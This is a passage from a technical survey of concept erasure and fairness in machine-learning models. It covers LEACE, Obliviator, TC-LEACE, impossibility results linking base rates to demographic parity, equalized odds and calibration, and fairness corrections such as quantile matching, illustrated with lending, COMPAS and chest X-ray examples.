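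This requirement is much stronger than the one LEACE meets. For ε to be zero, every plane through the space of activations must have the same share of both groups on any given side. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, this happens only if the two groups have identical distributions of activations. Exact demographic parity for every linear yes/no classifier therefore requires activations to be independent of group membership, not just equal on average across groups.

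Ravfogel and colleagues also study log-linear guardedness. A log-linear model turns linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does for two classes. Activations are log-linearly guarded if no such model can predict the group from them with a cross-entropy more than ε below that of the best constant prediction.

For binary tasks, they prove that a classifier's decisions leak no more than ε about the group, but only for simplified models that output one of two probabilities, δ or 1 − δ. A simplified model that predicts the group from a yes/no decision divides the activations along the same plane as the classifier, so it is one of the linear models that guardedness already rules out. The proof does not cover ordinary logistic regression, which can output any probability. In the normal example, logistic regression learns nothing about the group from the scores, although the decisions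 do reveal something.

### How a multiclass classifier recovers the group

With more than two classes, the leak can be total. In Ravfogel and colleagues' counterexample, the activations form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. If the clusters are equally large and centred at the points below, both groups have mean (0, 0), so the activations are linearly guarded.

Suppose an employer uses a linear classifier to assign applicants to four departments. The weight vectors are α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), for some positive α, and each applicant goes to the department with the highest score.

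| Activation | Group | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 | Department 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | a | 2α | 0 | −2α | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | b | 0 | 2α | 0 | −2α |
| (−1, −1) | a | −2α | 0 | 2α | 0 |
| (1, −1) | b | 0 | −2α | 0 | 2α |

Departments 1 and 3 receive only members of group a, and departments 2 and 4 only members of group b. Every score has the same average in both groups, but picking the highest score is nonlinear and recovers the group perfectly. Language models take a similar step when they choose the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

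With the same clusters, a yes/no classifier can accept the two groups at different rates. An employer that hired only people whose two coordinates sum to more than 1 would hire half of group a and nobody from group b. The binary theorem does not apply here because a simplified model with two output probabilities can detect the group.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how much of this happens in practice on short biographies encoded with BERT, an early Google language model. After a linear erasure of gender, classifiers that distinguished between two professions revealed little about gender on new data. But when they trained classifiers to choose labels that would reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about it. Those labels were not professions, so the experiment shows that the information was still available, but not that an ordinary profession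 classifier would use it.

### Later layers and other populations

If we erase a concept in the middle of a model, the nonlinear layers after it can make the group averages differ again. In the four-cluster example, a single ReLU layer can compute |v₁ + v₂|, the absolute value of the sum of the two coordinates, which is 2 for everyone in group a and 0 for everyone in group b.

Belrose and colleagues address this with concept scrubbing, which refits LEACE at every layer in turn, each time on activations that have passed through the earlier edits. They tested it by scrubbing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun, from several language models. The prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Linear erasure can therefore remove information that a model relies on heavily, but it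 does not protect against nonlinear steps between edits or after the last one. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee does not automatically extend to new data, because LEACE estimates averages and covariances from the population it is fitted on. Suppose the lender fits LEACE in Northtown, where a steady income is equally common in both groups. The edit removes the name signal and leaves the income signal alone. With this edit, approval rates in Southtown would be as unequal as before, and even the average scores would differ.

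LEACE also does not equalize the group averages among people with the same true outcome, which is the comparison that matters for equalized odds. A variant proposed by He and colleagues does.

### The claim that a guarded classifier is fair

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) made an early theoretical argument linking erasure to both demographic parity and equalized odds. They trained classifiers on tweets for tasks such as predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative, while trying to hide the author's race, gender or age. They called a representation guarded if no classifier could predict the attribute from it better than chance, and argued in an appendix that a classifier built on a guarded representation satisfies both criteria.

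The argument for demographic parity is sound in their setup because half of the tweets come from each group. If even the best possible classifier is right only 50% of the time, both groups must be equally likely given any value of the representation. The representation is then independent of the group, and so is any prediction made from it. With unbalanced data, chance accuracy would not establish independence. If 90% of the tweets came from one group, the best classifier could guess that group every time, even if the group's probability varied with the representation.

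Elazar and Goldberg's argument for equalized odds is invalid. They correctly derive that the true-positive and false-positive rates have the same sum in both groups, because the data are also balanced on sentiment within each group. They then conclude that each rate is equal across groups, which does not follow. Suppose a classifier labels every tweet from one group correctly and every tweet from the other wrongly. It predicts "positive" for half of each group, so its predictions are independent of group, and the two rates sum to 1 in both groups. Yet the true-positive rate is 100% in one group and 0% in the other. Equalized odds would follow if the representation were independent of group among tweets with the same true sentiment.

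Elazar and Goldberg's experiments also showed how hard it is to make a representation guarded. They used adversarial training, in which one network learns to predict the protected attribute while the encoder learns to make it fail. In one run, that network's accuracy in predicting race fell to 49%. A new network of the same architecture, trained on the finished representation, reached 56% on the same data and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. On balanced data, a decision that copied the new network's predictions at 56% accuracy would have a selection gap of 12 points.

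### Obliviator and full independence

Full independence rules out group differences that linear guardedness still allows. If the edited activations have the same distribution in both groups, no threshold, multiclass classifier or later layer can produce decisions whose distribution differs between the groups. *MUtE* (2026) notes that replacing every activation with the same constant would achieve independence. The hard part is achieving it while keeping the activations useful.

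*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance detects only linear relationships. HSIC in effect applies a large family of smooth functions to the activation and to the group, then adds up the squared covariances between the results. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the group are independent. In the four-cluster example, the product v₁v₂ is 1 for group a and −1 for group b, so HSIC detects a dependence that ordinary covariance misses.

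Let z be the edited activation and Y the outcome that the model is meant to predict. The basic objective is to minimise

HSIC(z,A) − HSIC(z,Y).

Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains a small neural network to make its output depend less on the group while still depending on Y and the original activation. It then searches for functions of that output that correlate strongly with the information to be kept and have no covariance with the group. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. The method can also run without labels for Y, but then only the dependence on the original activation protects useful information.

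After each round, Akbari and colleagues train ten nonlinear classifiers to predict the group and record the highest accuracy. They stop when that accuracy is close to what they would get by always guessing the larger group. The earlier methods they tested did not reach this level.

The loss of accuracy from erasure depends on the data and the model. One experiment used tweets encoded with DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis, with dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated in the data, reducing the accuracy of race prediction to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same degree of erasure lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. The demographic parity gap fell from 10.8 to 2.4 points in the balanced data and from 37.5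 to 6.7 points in the skewed data. In the skewed data, the gap had been only 2.0 points at an earlier stage, when race could still be predicted with 65% accuracy, so removing more information about race did not always reduce the gap for the classifier in use.

On biographies labelled with 28 professions, Obliviator erased gender from the representations of BERT and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model. When it had access to profession labels during erasure, the accuracy of profession prediction fell slightly for DeepSeek and more for BERT. The demographic parity gap below is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicts each profession, averaged over professions.

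| | BERT, before | BERT, after | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap (points) | 2.04 | 1.47 | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| True-positive rate gap (points) | 15.7 | 4.6 | 15.2 | 6.6 |

The demographic parity gaps look small partly because they are averages over many professions, most of them rare. With every profession counted equally, BERT's remaining gaps add up to 41 points. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, someone who saw only the predicted professions could guess gender correctly about 60% of the time. If the predictions were fully independent of gender, those guesses would be right only 50% of the time, so the erasure was incomplete. The method did much better on a binary task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, where the gap between dialects fell from 21.9 points to 0.6.

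Obliviator has no counterpart to LEACE's theorem, because its training may stop short of zero dependence and HSIC is estimated from a sample. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report better accuracy than Obliviator at the same level of erasure. Their method compresses each activation into a code that should be independent of the concept, then rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept together. They prove that if the code is fully independent of the concept and the activation is rebuilt perfectly, the code keeps as much information as any concept-free code can. They do not prove that training on a finite sample meets these conditions. They also assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. CV strength in the hiring example breaks this assumption because it is more often high in group a, so no edit can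 both preserve it exactly and hide the group.

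## Theory: why erasure cannot deliver all the criteria at once

When groups have different base rates, the true outcome is correlated with the group, just as CV strength is in the hiring example. An informative model that makes mistakes can then satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, however its activations are edited.

### The base-rate identity

The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds follows from a short identity. Let p_a and p_b be the base rates, and write TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. Every approved applicant is either a good borrower or a bad one, so group a's approval rate is

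p_a TPR_a + (1 − p_a) FPR_a.

Subtracting the same expression for group b and rearranging gives

approval gap = p_a (TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a)(FPR_a − FPR_b) + (p_a − p_b)(TPR_b − FPR_b).

The first two terms compare people with the same outcome. The last term contains the predictive signal, TPR_b − FPR_b, which is how much more often the model approves good borrowers than bad ones. It is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect predictor. In Southtown, the approval gap is 25 percentage points, of which 11.4 come from the true-positive rates, 6.2 from the false-positive rates and 7.4 from the base rates.

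Equalized odds makes the first two terms zero, and demographic parity makes the whole gap zero. Together they leave

(p_a − p_b)(TPR − FPR) = 0.

If the base rates differ, the model must approve good and bad borrowers equally often. Approving everyone would do, and so would a lottery.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the same identity for whole distributions, so the identity also applies to activations. Suppose an edit gives the activations the same distribution in the two groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome. If the base rates differ, the activations must then be useless for predicting the outcome. The paper calls this the impossibility of fair feature learning. Features that meet only one of the two conditions can still be informative.

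### Calibration and the COMPAS dispute

If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. The lender's calibrated scores average 0.5 in Southtown's group a and 0.35 in group b. A score with the same distribution in both groups would have the same average in both, so it could not be calibrated in both. LEACE also equalises the average of every linear score across groups, so when base rates differ, no linear score computed from the erased activations can be calibrated in both groups.

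The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration conflicts with balanced errors uses the same fact. Let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y the average score of people with a positive one, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Calibration then requires

(1 − p)x + py = p

in each group. For Southtown's base rates, the two equations are 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.65x + 0.35y = 0.35. Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The argument does not depend on how the model computes its scores or on whether it uses the group, so no concept intervention can get around it.

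A dispute over COMPAS, a score that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, arose from this conflict. In 2016, the news outlet ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend.

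Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims on 6,150 defendants from Broward County. COMPAS satisfied Northpointe's criterion at every cut-off from 4 upwards, and its error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 too low, but the difference persisted at the 7 they preferred. Chouldechova explained the pattern with an equation. If PPV is the share of people with high-risk ratings who reoffend, then in each group

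FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. A tool with the same PPV and true-positive rate in both groups must therefore have a false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, and both sides' descriptions of COMPAS were correct.

The choice of criterion affects defendants. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed number of years to a sentence, the difference in average sentence between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is that number multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates.

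### The penalty at equal outcomes

He and colleagues carried the conflict over to linear concept erasure. They call ordinary erasure global, because it equalises the groups' average activations without regard to the outcome. For a linear score, let m be a group's average among people with a negative outcome, and let d be the amount by which its average is higher among people with a positive outcome. The group's overall average is m + pd. Erasure makes this equal in both groups, so

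m_a − m_b = p_b d_b − p_a d_a.

Suppose the base rate is 0.6 in group a and 0.4 in group b, and scores for the two outcomes are one point apart in both groups. Then m_a − m_b = −0.2, so members of group a must score 0.2 points lower than members of group b with the same outcome, because group a has the higher base rate.

To see the effect on decisions, suppose the scores of people in the same group with the same outcome are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, and erasure only shifts the scores.

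| | Group a, before | Group b, before | Group a, after | Group b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, positive outcome | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Average score, negative outcome | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average score, everyone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share accepted | 56.8% | 43.2% | 51.9% | 48.1% |
| True-positive rate | 84.1% | 84.1% | 78.8% | 88.5% |
| False-positive rate | 15.9% | 15.9% | 11.5% | 21.2% |

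The model satisfied equalized odds before the erasure. Afterwards, the selection gap fell from 13.7 points to 3.8, but the true-positive and false-positive rates each differed by 9.7 points between groups.

Another way to equalise the groups' overall averages, besides the shift, is to place the average scores for the outcomes 1.5 times as far apart in group b as in group a. But then, for at least one outcome, people in the two groups would still get different scores on average. If the groups' averages must match for each outcome as well as overall, d must be zero, and the score no longer predicts the outcome. He and colleagues prove in general that when base rates differ, global erasure must either destroy the linear signal about the outcome or leave linear information about the group among people with the same outcome.

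A better eraser would not resolve the conflict, which comes from the aim of erasing group information globally. He et al. prove a similar result for methods that pursue full independence, such as Obliviator. Any informative score computed from the edited activations must still depend on the group among people with the same outcome.

Equal base rates remove the conflict but do not guarantee equalized odds, as the counterexample to Elazar and Goldberg's argument showed. LEACE also removes only one direction for a two-group concept. If the groups differ along one direction among people who repay and along another among people who default, LEACE cannot remove both.

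### Erasing the group within each outcome

He and colleagues propose a remedy, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It uses LEACE's formula with a different target. For each outcome y, it computes the covariance between the activations and the group among people with that outcome,

c_y = Cov(v, A | Y = y),

and it removes the two directions c₀ and c₁ after whitening. On the data used for fitting, every linear score then has the same average in both groups among people with the same outcome. In the example above, TC-LEACE would leave the scores as they were, since the groups already match at each outcome.

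Fitting TC-LEACE requires data labelled with both the group and the outcome. Once fitted, it applies the same transformation to every input without using either label.

TC-LEACE gives up global guardedness. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be group a's share of the people with positive and negative outcomes. The edited activation v′ satisfies

Cov(v′, A) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(v′, Y).

A linear predictor can therefore still extract information about the group from v′, but only what could be inferred from the outcome. In the example, the selection gap would stay at 13.7 points. TC-LEACE also does not guarantee equalized odds, because it equalises average scores, not the shares of scores above a threshold. The error rates match in the example only because the scores have the same spread in both groups.

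### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues designed their experiments around privacy. For instance, a hospital might want to share image representations that are useful for one diagnosis without disclosing other facts about its patients. They measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

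One set of tests used CelebA, 202,599 photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes. From these labels, He and colleagues formed 85 pairs of an attribute to predict and an attribute to hide, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and tested each pair on four image models. After LEACE, a linear probe for the hidden attribute scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theorem implies. On new photographs, classifiers that were also given the value of the attribute to predict still recovered the hidden one with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, mostly by using nonlinear information.

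Linear prediction lost more performance when the two attributes were more strongly associated, and the loss came mainly from comparisons between people who differed in the hidden attribute, as the theory predicts. In the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs, losses on these comparisons lowered the AUROC by 0.031 to 0.039. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. It made almost no difference for moderately associated pairs and was slightly worse than LEACE for weakly associated ones. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

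The medical test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The outcome was a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The table gives AUROCs for a model trained on chest X-rays. The second and third rows compare patients who have a pneumothorax with patients who have neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

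| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear detection of pneumothorax, all patients | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear detection, pneumothorax with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Linear detection, pneumothorax without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Neural network's detection of pneumothorax, all patients | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detection of the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

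The second row shows the forced penalty. Patients with tubes have a higher base rate of collapsed lung, so LEACE lowered their scores, and the linear classifier became much worse at detecting the condition in them. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of LEACE's overall loss and left the tube no easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The neural network lost little under either method, because it could use nonlinear information that linear erasure leaves in place.

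Subtracting each group's average activation, which requires a group label for every input, did worse than no edit. The subtraction pushed patients with the same diagnosis apart, which raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube among such patients from 0.877 to 0.944.

The groups in this test are defined by a treatment, so it is limited evidence about race or sex. Patients get tubes because they have a collapsed lung, so the base rate of collapsed lung is about 88% with a tube and 11% without, a gap of 77 points. In the three datasets that Matsui Smola and Smola use, the gaps between demographic groups are 9 to 20 points, and the forced penalty is proportional to the gap. The strongly associated CelebA pairs, with an average gap of 23 points, are a better guide to the size of the effect, although few of them involve a demographic attribute. Some of the original classifier's accuracy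 also came from using the visible tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis, so losing part of it does little harm, but LEACE also worsened detection among patients without tubes.

Neither set of tests measured acceptance or error rates at a threshold. He et al. expect that globally erasing race or sex from medical images would suppress real differences between groups in how common a disease is, but they did not test this.

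### The Pokémon theorem

The Pokémon theorem, named after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all", limits what we can establish by checking several compatible criteria, which is a natural response to these conflicts.

Suppose an auditor checks only that equal shares of two groups score above 0.5. Half of group a scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8, while half of group b scores 0.4 and half scores 0.6. The scores pass this check, but a lender with a threshold of 0.7 would approve half of group a and nobody from group b. Even if the auditor added a check at 0.7, the groups could still differ at another threshold.

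Matsui Smola and Smola treat a criterion as a function c(x) whose average should be the same in both groups. They prove that for any finite list of such criteria, two groups can satisfy them all and still have different distributions, as long as the data can take infinitely many values. With m criteria, we can change the share of group b that falls in each of m + 2 separate regions of the data. Keeping all m averages and the total probability unchanged imposes m + 1 linear equations on m + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero change always satisfies them. Any remaining difference between the distributions violates a criterion not on the list. Unlike the earlier conflicts, this can happen even when the base rates are equal.

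LEACE in effect satisfies a finite list of conditions, since it equalises the average of each coordinate of the activations across groups. Matsui Smola and Smola did something comparable with the input features of three datasets (adults' incomes, COMPAS, and incomes in the Californian census survey), reweighting the data until every feature had the same average in both groups. A statistical test for any difference between distributions still detected a difference between the groups in all three datasets.

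Longer lists of criteria do help. When Matsui Smola and Smola chose the criteria along which the data varied most, they needed 2 to account for 90% of the squared difference between the groups in COMPAS, 12 in the data on adults' incomes, and 30 in the Californian data.

The theorem matters less for a fixed yes/no decision. A decision has only two possible values, so equal approval rates mean that its distribution is the same in both groups. Equal true-positive and false-positive rates mean that its distribution is also the same in both groups among people with the same outcome. The theorem matters more for scores and activations, because someone could later apply any threshold to them or train any classifier on them.

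Matsui Smola and Smola also define "unfairness" very broadly, as any remaining difference between the groups' distributions. If one group of applicants is older, for example, some criterion is violated even if the lender never uses age. They acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

### How much signal a small gap allows

Exact equality is a stricter demand than most regulators or employers would make. For a yes/no decision, let ε be the gap in selection rates, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. Matsui Smola and Smola derive from the base-rate identity that in each group

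|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ)/|p_a − p_b|.

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the gaps of a decision with a signal of 0.5 must add up to at least 10 points. In the forced-penalty example, ε + ρ was 13.7 points before erasure and 13.5 points after it, each the smallest total possible for the signal the model had at that point. Erasure moved nearly all of the unfairness from selection rates to error rates.

A model can reduce the total by giving up signal. If it ignores the features of a random half of applicants and gives that half the same decision, both the gaps and the signal halve. This method reaches every point on the frontier that has less signal than the starting rule, provided that rule has equal error rates. Getting more signal than the best rule with equal error rates requires unequal error rates.

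Matsui Smola and Smola calculated the frontier for their three datasets. The last column is the base-rate gap multiplied by the best signal available with equal error rates.

| Dataset | Groups | Base-rate gap | Best signal with equal error rates | Smallest selection gap at that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' incomes | Men and women | 19.9 points | 0.63 | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 13.2 points | 0.31 | 4.0 points |
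| Californian incomes | White and non-white respondents | 8.6 points | 0.64 | 5.5 points |

On new data, the rules came close to the frontier for both income datasets. For COMPAS, the gaps were nearly twice the minimum for the signal achieved, though the dataset was too small to tell whether this was due to chance. Classifiers trained on the output of three existing methods for learning fair features mostly had gaps larger than the minimum for their signal.

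### Does exact impossibility matter in practice?

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but their bound loosens quickly as the allowed error grows. If the fairness conditions can be off by a relative error of 1%, the base rates must be within 10.5 points of each other, or the average score of people with a positive outcome must be at least 0.895. At 5%, the base rates can differ by 32 points, so the theorem no longer restricts a model for the COMPAS defendants.

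The identity that Matsui Smola and Smola use gives a tighter limit. If a calibrated score averages s points higher for positive outcomes than for negative ones, the groups' average scores must differ by at least

|p_a − p_b|(1 − s)

among people with one of the two outcomes. For Southtown's group a, s is 0.36, so the gap must be at least 0.15 × 0.64, or 9.6 points. With base rates 5 points apart, the same accuracy would require a gap of only 3.2 points.

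Yes/no decisions leave more room to satisfy several criteria approximately. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the mathematically possible combinations of false-positive rates, false-negative rates and PPV when each could differ slightly between groups. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points for each, they found many combinations when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

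The COMPAS base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV is 65% and the true-positive rate is 50% in both groups, Chouldechova's equation gives false-positive rates of 28% and 17%, respectively. If PPV is instead 67.5% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants, and the true-positive rates are 47.5% and 52.5%, the false-positive rates are 24% and 20%. The gaps in PPV, true-positive rate and false-positive rate are then all at most 5 points.

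Bell and colleagues also examined 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets. They asked whether a given number of people could be selected in a way that met all three criteria within the tolerance without lowering PPV. For predicting employment in New York, such a selection existed at every size they considered, whether they grouped people by sex or by race. For one Ukrainian school exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, no such selection existed at any size. The position paper *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites such research to argue that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice.

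But even if a combination of rates is possible, no one may be able to train a model that achieves it. The searches on real data used the true outcomes to pick people, but a lender has to pick applicants before knowing who will repay. The results therefore rule out some impossibility claims without showing that an ordinary model, or one with a concept erased, would fall within the tolerance.

Tolerating some gap between groups also preserves more accuracy when only one criterion matters. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) reports a simulation in which removing almost half of the gap between two groups reduced accuracy by only about a quarter as much as removing all of it would have. When both selection rates and error rates matter, a tolerance doesn't have this advantage once the model has reached equal error rates, because each further reduction in the total gap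 along the frontier removes a proportional amount of signal.

How much this matters for a concept intervention depends mainly on how much the groups' base rates differ. If they differ by 2 points, a decision with a signal of 0.6 must have gaps totalling only 1.2 points, which few people would object to. If they differ by 20 points, the gaps total 12 points, and someone has to decide whether they should be in selection rates or error rates. Applying global erasure settles that choice by default, because it equalises averages without using the outcomes.

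## Theory: interventions fitted to a group target

A lender that has chosen one criterion can often meet it exactly with an edit applied to one applicant at a time, but the designer must set the edit's parameters using population data. Demographic parity requires data on groups and scores, and equalized odds also requires data on outcomes.

### Equalized odds by lottery

Southtown's lender approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad borrowers in group a, but only 57% and 8% in group b. Hardt and colleagues' corrected predictor can equalise these rates. Within each group, the lender can keep its decisions, reverse them, approve everyone, approve no one, or choose at random between these policies. On a graph of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, the points it can reach form a quadrilateral for each group. Any point inside both quadrilaterals gives equalized odds, and Hardt and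 colleagues use a linear program to find the one with the lowest expected loss.

If the groups are equally large and both kinds of error cost the same, the solution for Southtown is as follows.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loan with a steady income | 75.8% | 100% |
| Chance of a loan without one | 0% | 8.1% |
| Approval rate | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| True-positive rate | 60.6% | 60.6% |
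| False-positive rate | 15.2% | 15.2% |

The correction achieves equalized odds by creating a counterfactual gap. The original lender ignored names, but after the correction a group b name raises an applicant's chance of a loan by 14.1 percentage points on average. The share of correct decisions falls from 80% to 74.5%.

A score gives the lender more choice, because each threshold produces a different pair of error rates. Equal opportunity requires only one fixed threshold per group. Equalized odds usually requires some random decisions as well. In the group whose outcomes are easier to predict, the lender approves everyone above an upper threshold, rejects everyone below a lower one, and uses a lottery for applicants between the two.

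Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness criteria, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender profits from people with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit much more than equal opportunity because the lender had to treat every group as if it were as hard to predict as the hardest one.

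They also proved that if a score equals each person's true chance of a positive outcome, given their features and group, no other use of the features can do better than this kind of correction. With such a score, editing the model's inner layers would have no advantage over adjusting its output.

### The same correction inside the model

Group-specific thresholds can be rewritten as an edit to activations. Suppose the model's last step computes a linear score ⟨w,v⟩ + c and approves people who score above t. To give group g the threshold t_g instead, we can replace the activation v with

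v′ = v + (t − t_g)w/‖w‖².

The intervention raises the score of each person in group g by t − t_g, so they pass the common threshold t exactly when their original score was above t_g. This is steering with a strength that depends on the group. Designers can also search for a suitable transformation by trial and error, as in *DSO*, which uses reinforcement learning.

### Quantile matching

A score satisfies demographic parity when its distribution is the same in every group, so selection rates match at any threshold. Quantile matching achieves this by giving the same new score to people who have the same rank within their own groups.

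Let F_g(r) be the share of group g that scores at most r, and let Q_g(s) be the score at rank s in that group, so that Q_g(0.5) is the median. If π_h is group h's share of the population, a person in group g with score r gets the new score

r′ = Σ_h π_h Q_h(F_g(r)).

Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1 and means of 1 and 0. A threshold of 1 selects 50% of the first group and 15.9% of the second. The intervention moves the median score in each group to the average of the two medians, 0.5. Because the spreads are equal, it lowers every score in the first group by 0.5 and raises every score in the second by 0.5. The same threshold then selects 30.9% of each group.

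Shifting the groups to equalise their averages is not enough to equalise selection rates when their spreads differ. In the earlier example of two groups with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 4, equalising the averages left selection rates of 15.9% and 30.9% at a threshold of 1. Quantile matching gives both groups a standard deviation of 1.5, so the same threshold selects 25.2% of each.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) shows that a transformation of this kind, applied to the best unconstrained predictions, gives the smallest squared error that demographic parity allows. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) defines the squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions as the average squared difference between scores at the same rank. Quantile matching moves every group to the barycenter, the distribution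 closest to all of them on this measure.

The designer can also reduce the difference between groups without removing it entirely. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* sets a maximum distance between the groups' distributions and derives the best predictor within that limit. If the limit is 0.4 in the example with means of 1 and 0, each score moves by 0.3 instead of the 0.5 needed for full parity. This removes 60% of the difference in means, adds 36% as much squared error as full parity would, and leaves selection rates of 38.2% and 24.2%.

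### When ablation is enough

Removing the group signal is sometimes the right correction for equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that show when it is. In both, group membership A is 1 or −1, and outcomes are positive for 88% of one group and 12% of the other.

An insurer might score drivers by A + X, where X is a driving record. If X has the same distribution in both groups among drivers with the same outcome, ablating A leaves X as the score, which satisfies equalized odds.

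In the other case, a lender scores people by their wealth W and never uses their group A. Wealth is distributed differently in the two groups, and repayment depends only on wealth. The score W fails equalized odds, and ablating the group signal does not change it because the score does not contain that signal. The corrected score is W − A, which does use the group.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that the groups, outcomes, original scores and corrected scores have the same joint distribution in both situations. No audit based only on those quantities can show whether ablation would work. Changing only the group signal would reveal the difference, because the insurer's score would change by 2 and the lender's would stay the same.

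### Ideal distributions

In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) try to move a model's activations to a distribution on which accuracy and fairness no longer conflict. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier on it, which may use the person's group, is exactly fair however the user weights false approvals against false refusals.

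For a single normally distributed feature, let μ_1g and μ_0g be its averages among people in group g with positive and negative outcomes, σ_1g and σ_0g the standard deviations, and p_g the base rate. The distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if

- (μ_1a − μ_0a)/σ_1a = (μ_1b − μ_0b)/σ_1b, so the outcomes are equally well separated in both groups;
- σ_1a/σ_0a = σ_1b/σ_0b, so the spreads for the two outcomes have the same ratio in both groups;
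- p_a/(1 − p_a) = p_b/(1 − p_b), so the base rates are equal.

Under these conditions, the best classifier also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, though the groups' features may still differ a lot. Suppose the base rates are equal and the classifier uses one feature. In group a, the feature averages 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In group b, it averages 5 for positives and 3 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1. This distribution is ideal, but only a classifier that uses a different threshold for each group will be fair. A model with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would accept almost everyone in group b.

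If a distribution is not ideal, Sharma and colleagues look for the nearest ideal one. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. In the version they call affirmative action, only the disadvantaged group's features change, and the search is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently. With a single feature, the solution has an explicit formula. Changing both groups can keep the new distribution closer to the original, but the problem is no longer convex, so they search over a grid of values.

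### The base-rate condition

Editing activations cannot change how many people in each group repay their loans, so it cannot make base rates equal. We also cannot drop the condition that base rates be equal. Among people whose true chance of repaying is 80%, there is one bad borrower for every four good ones, or (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.25 bad borrowers per good one. If we calculate this ratio for each good borrower in a group and take the average, we get the group's overall ratio of bad to good borrowers, (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of the group that repays.

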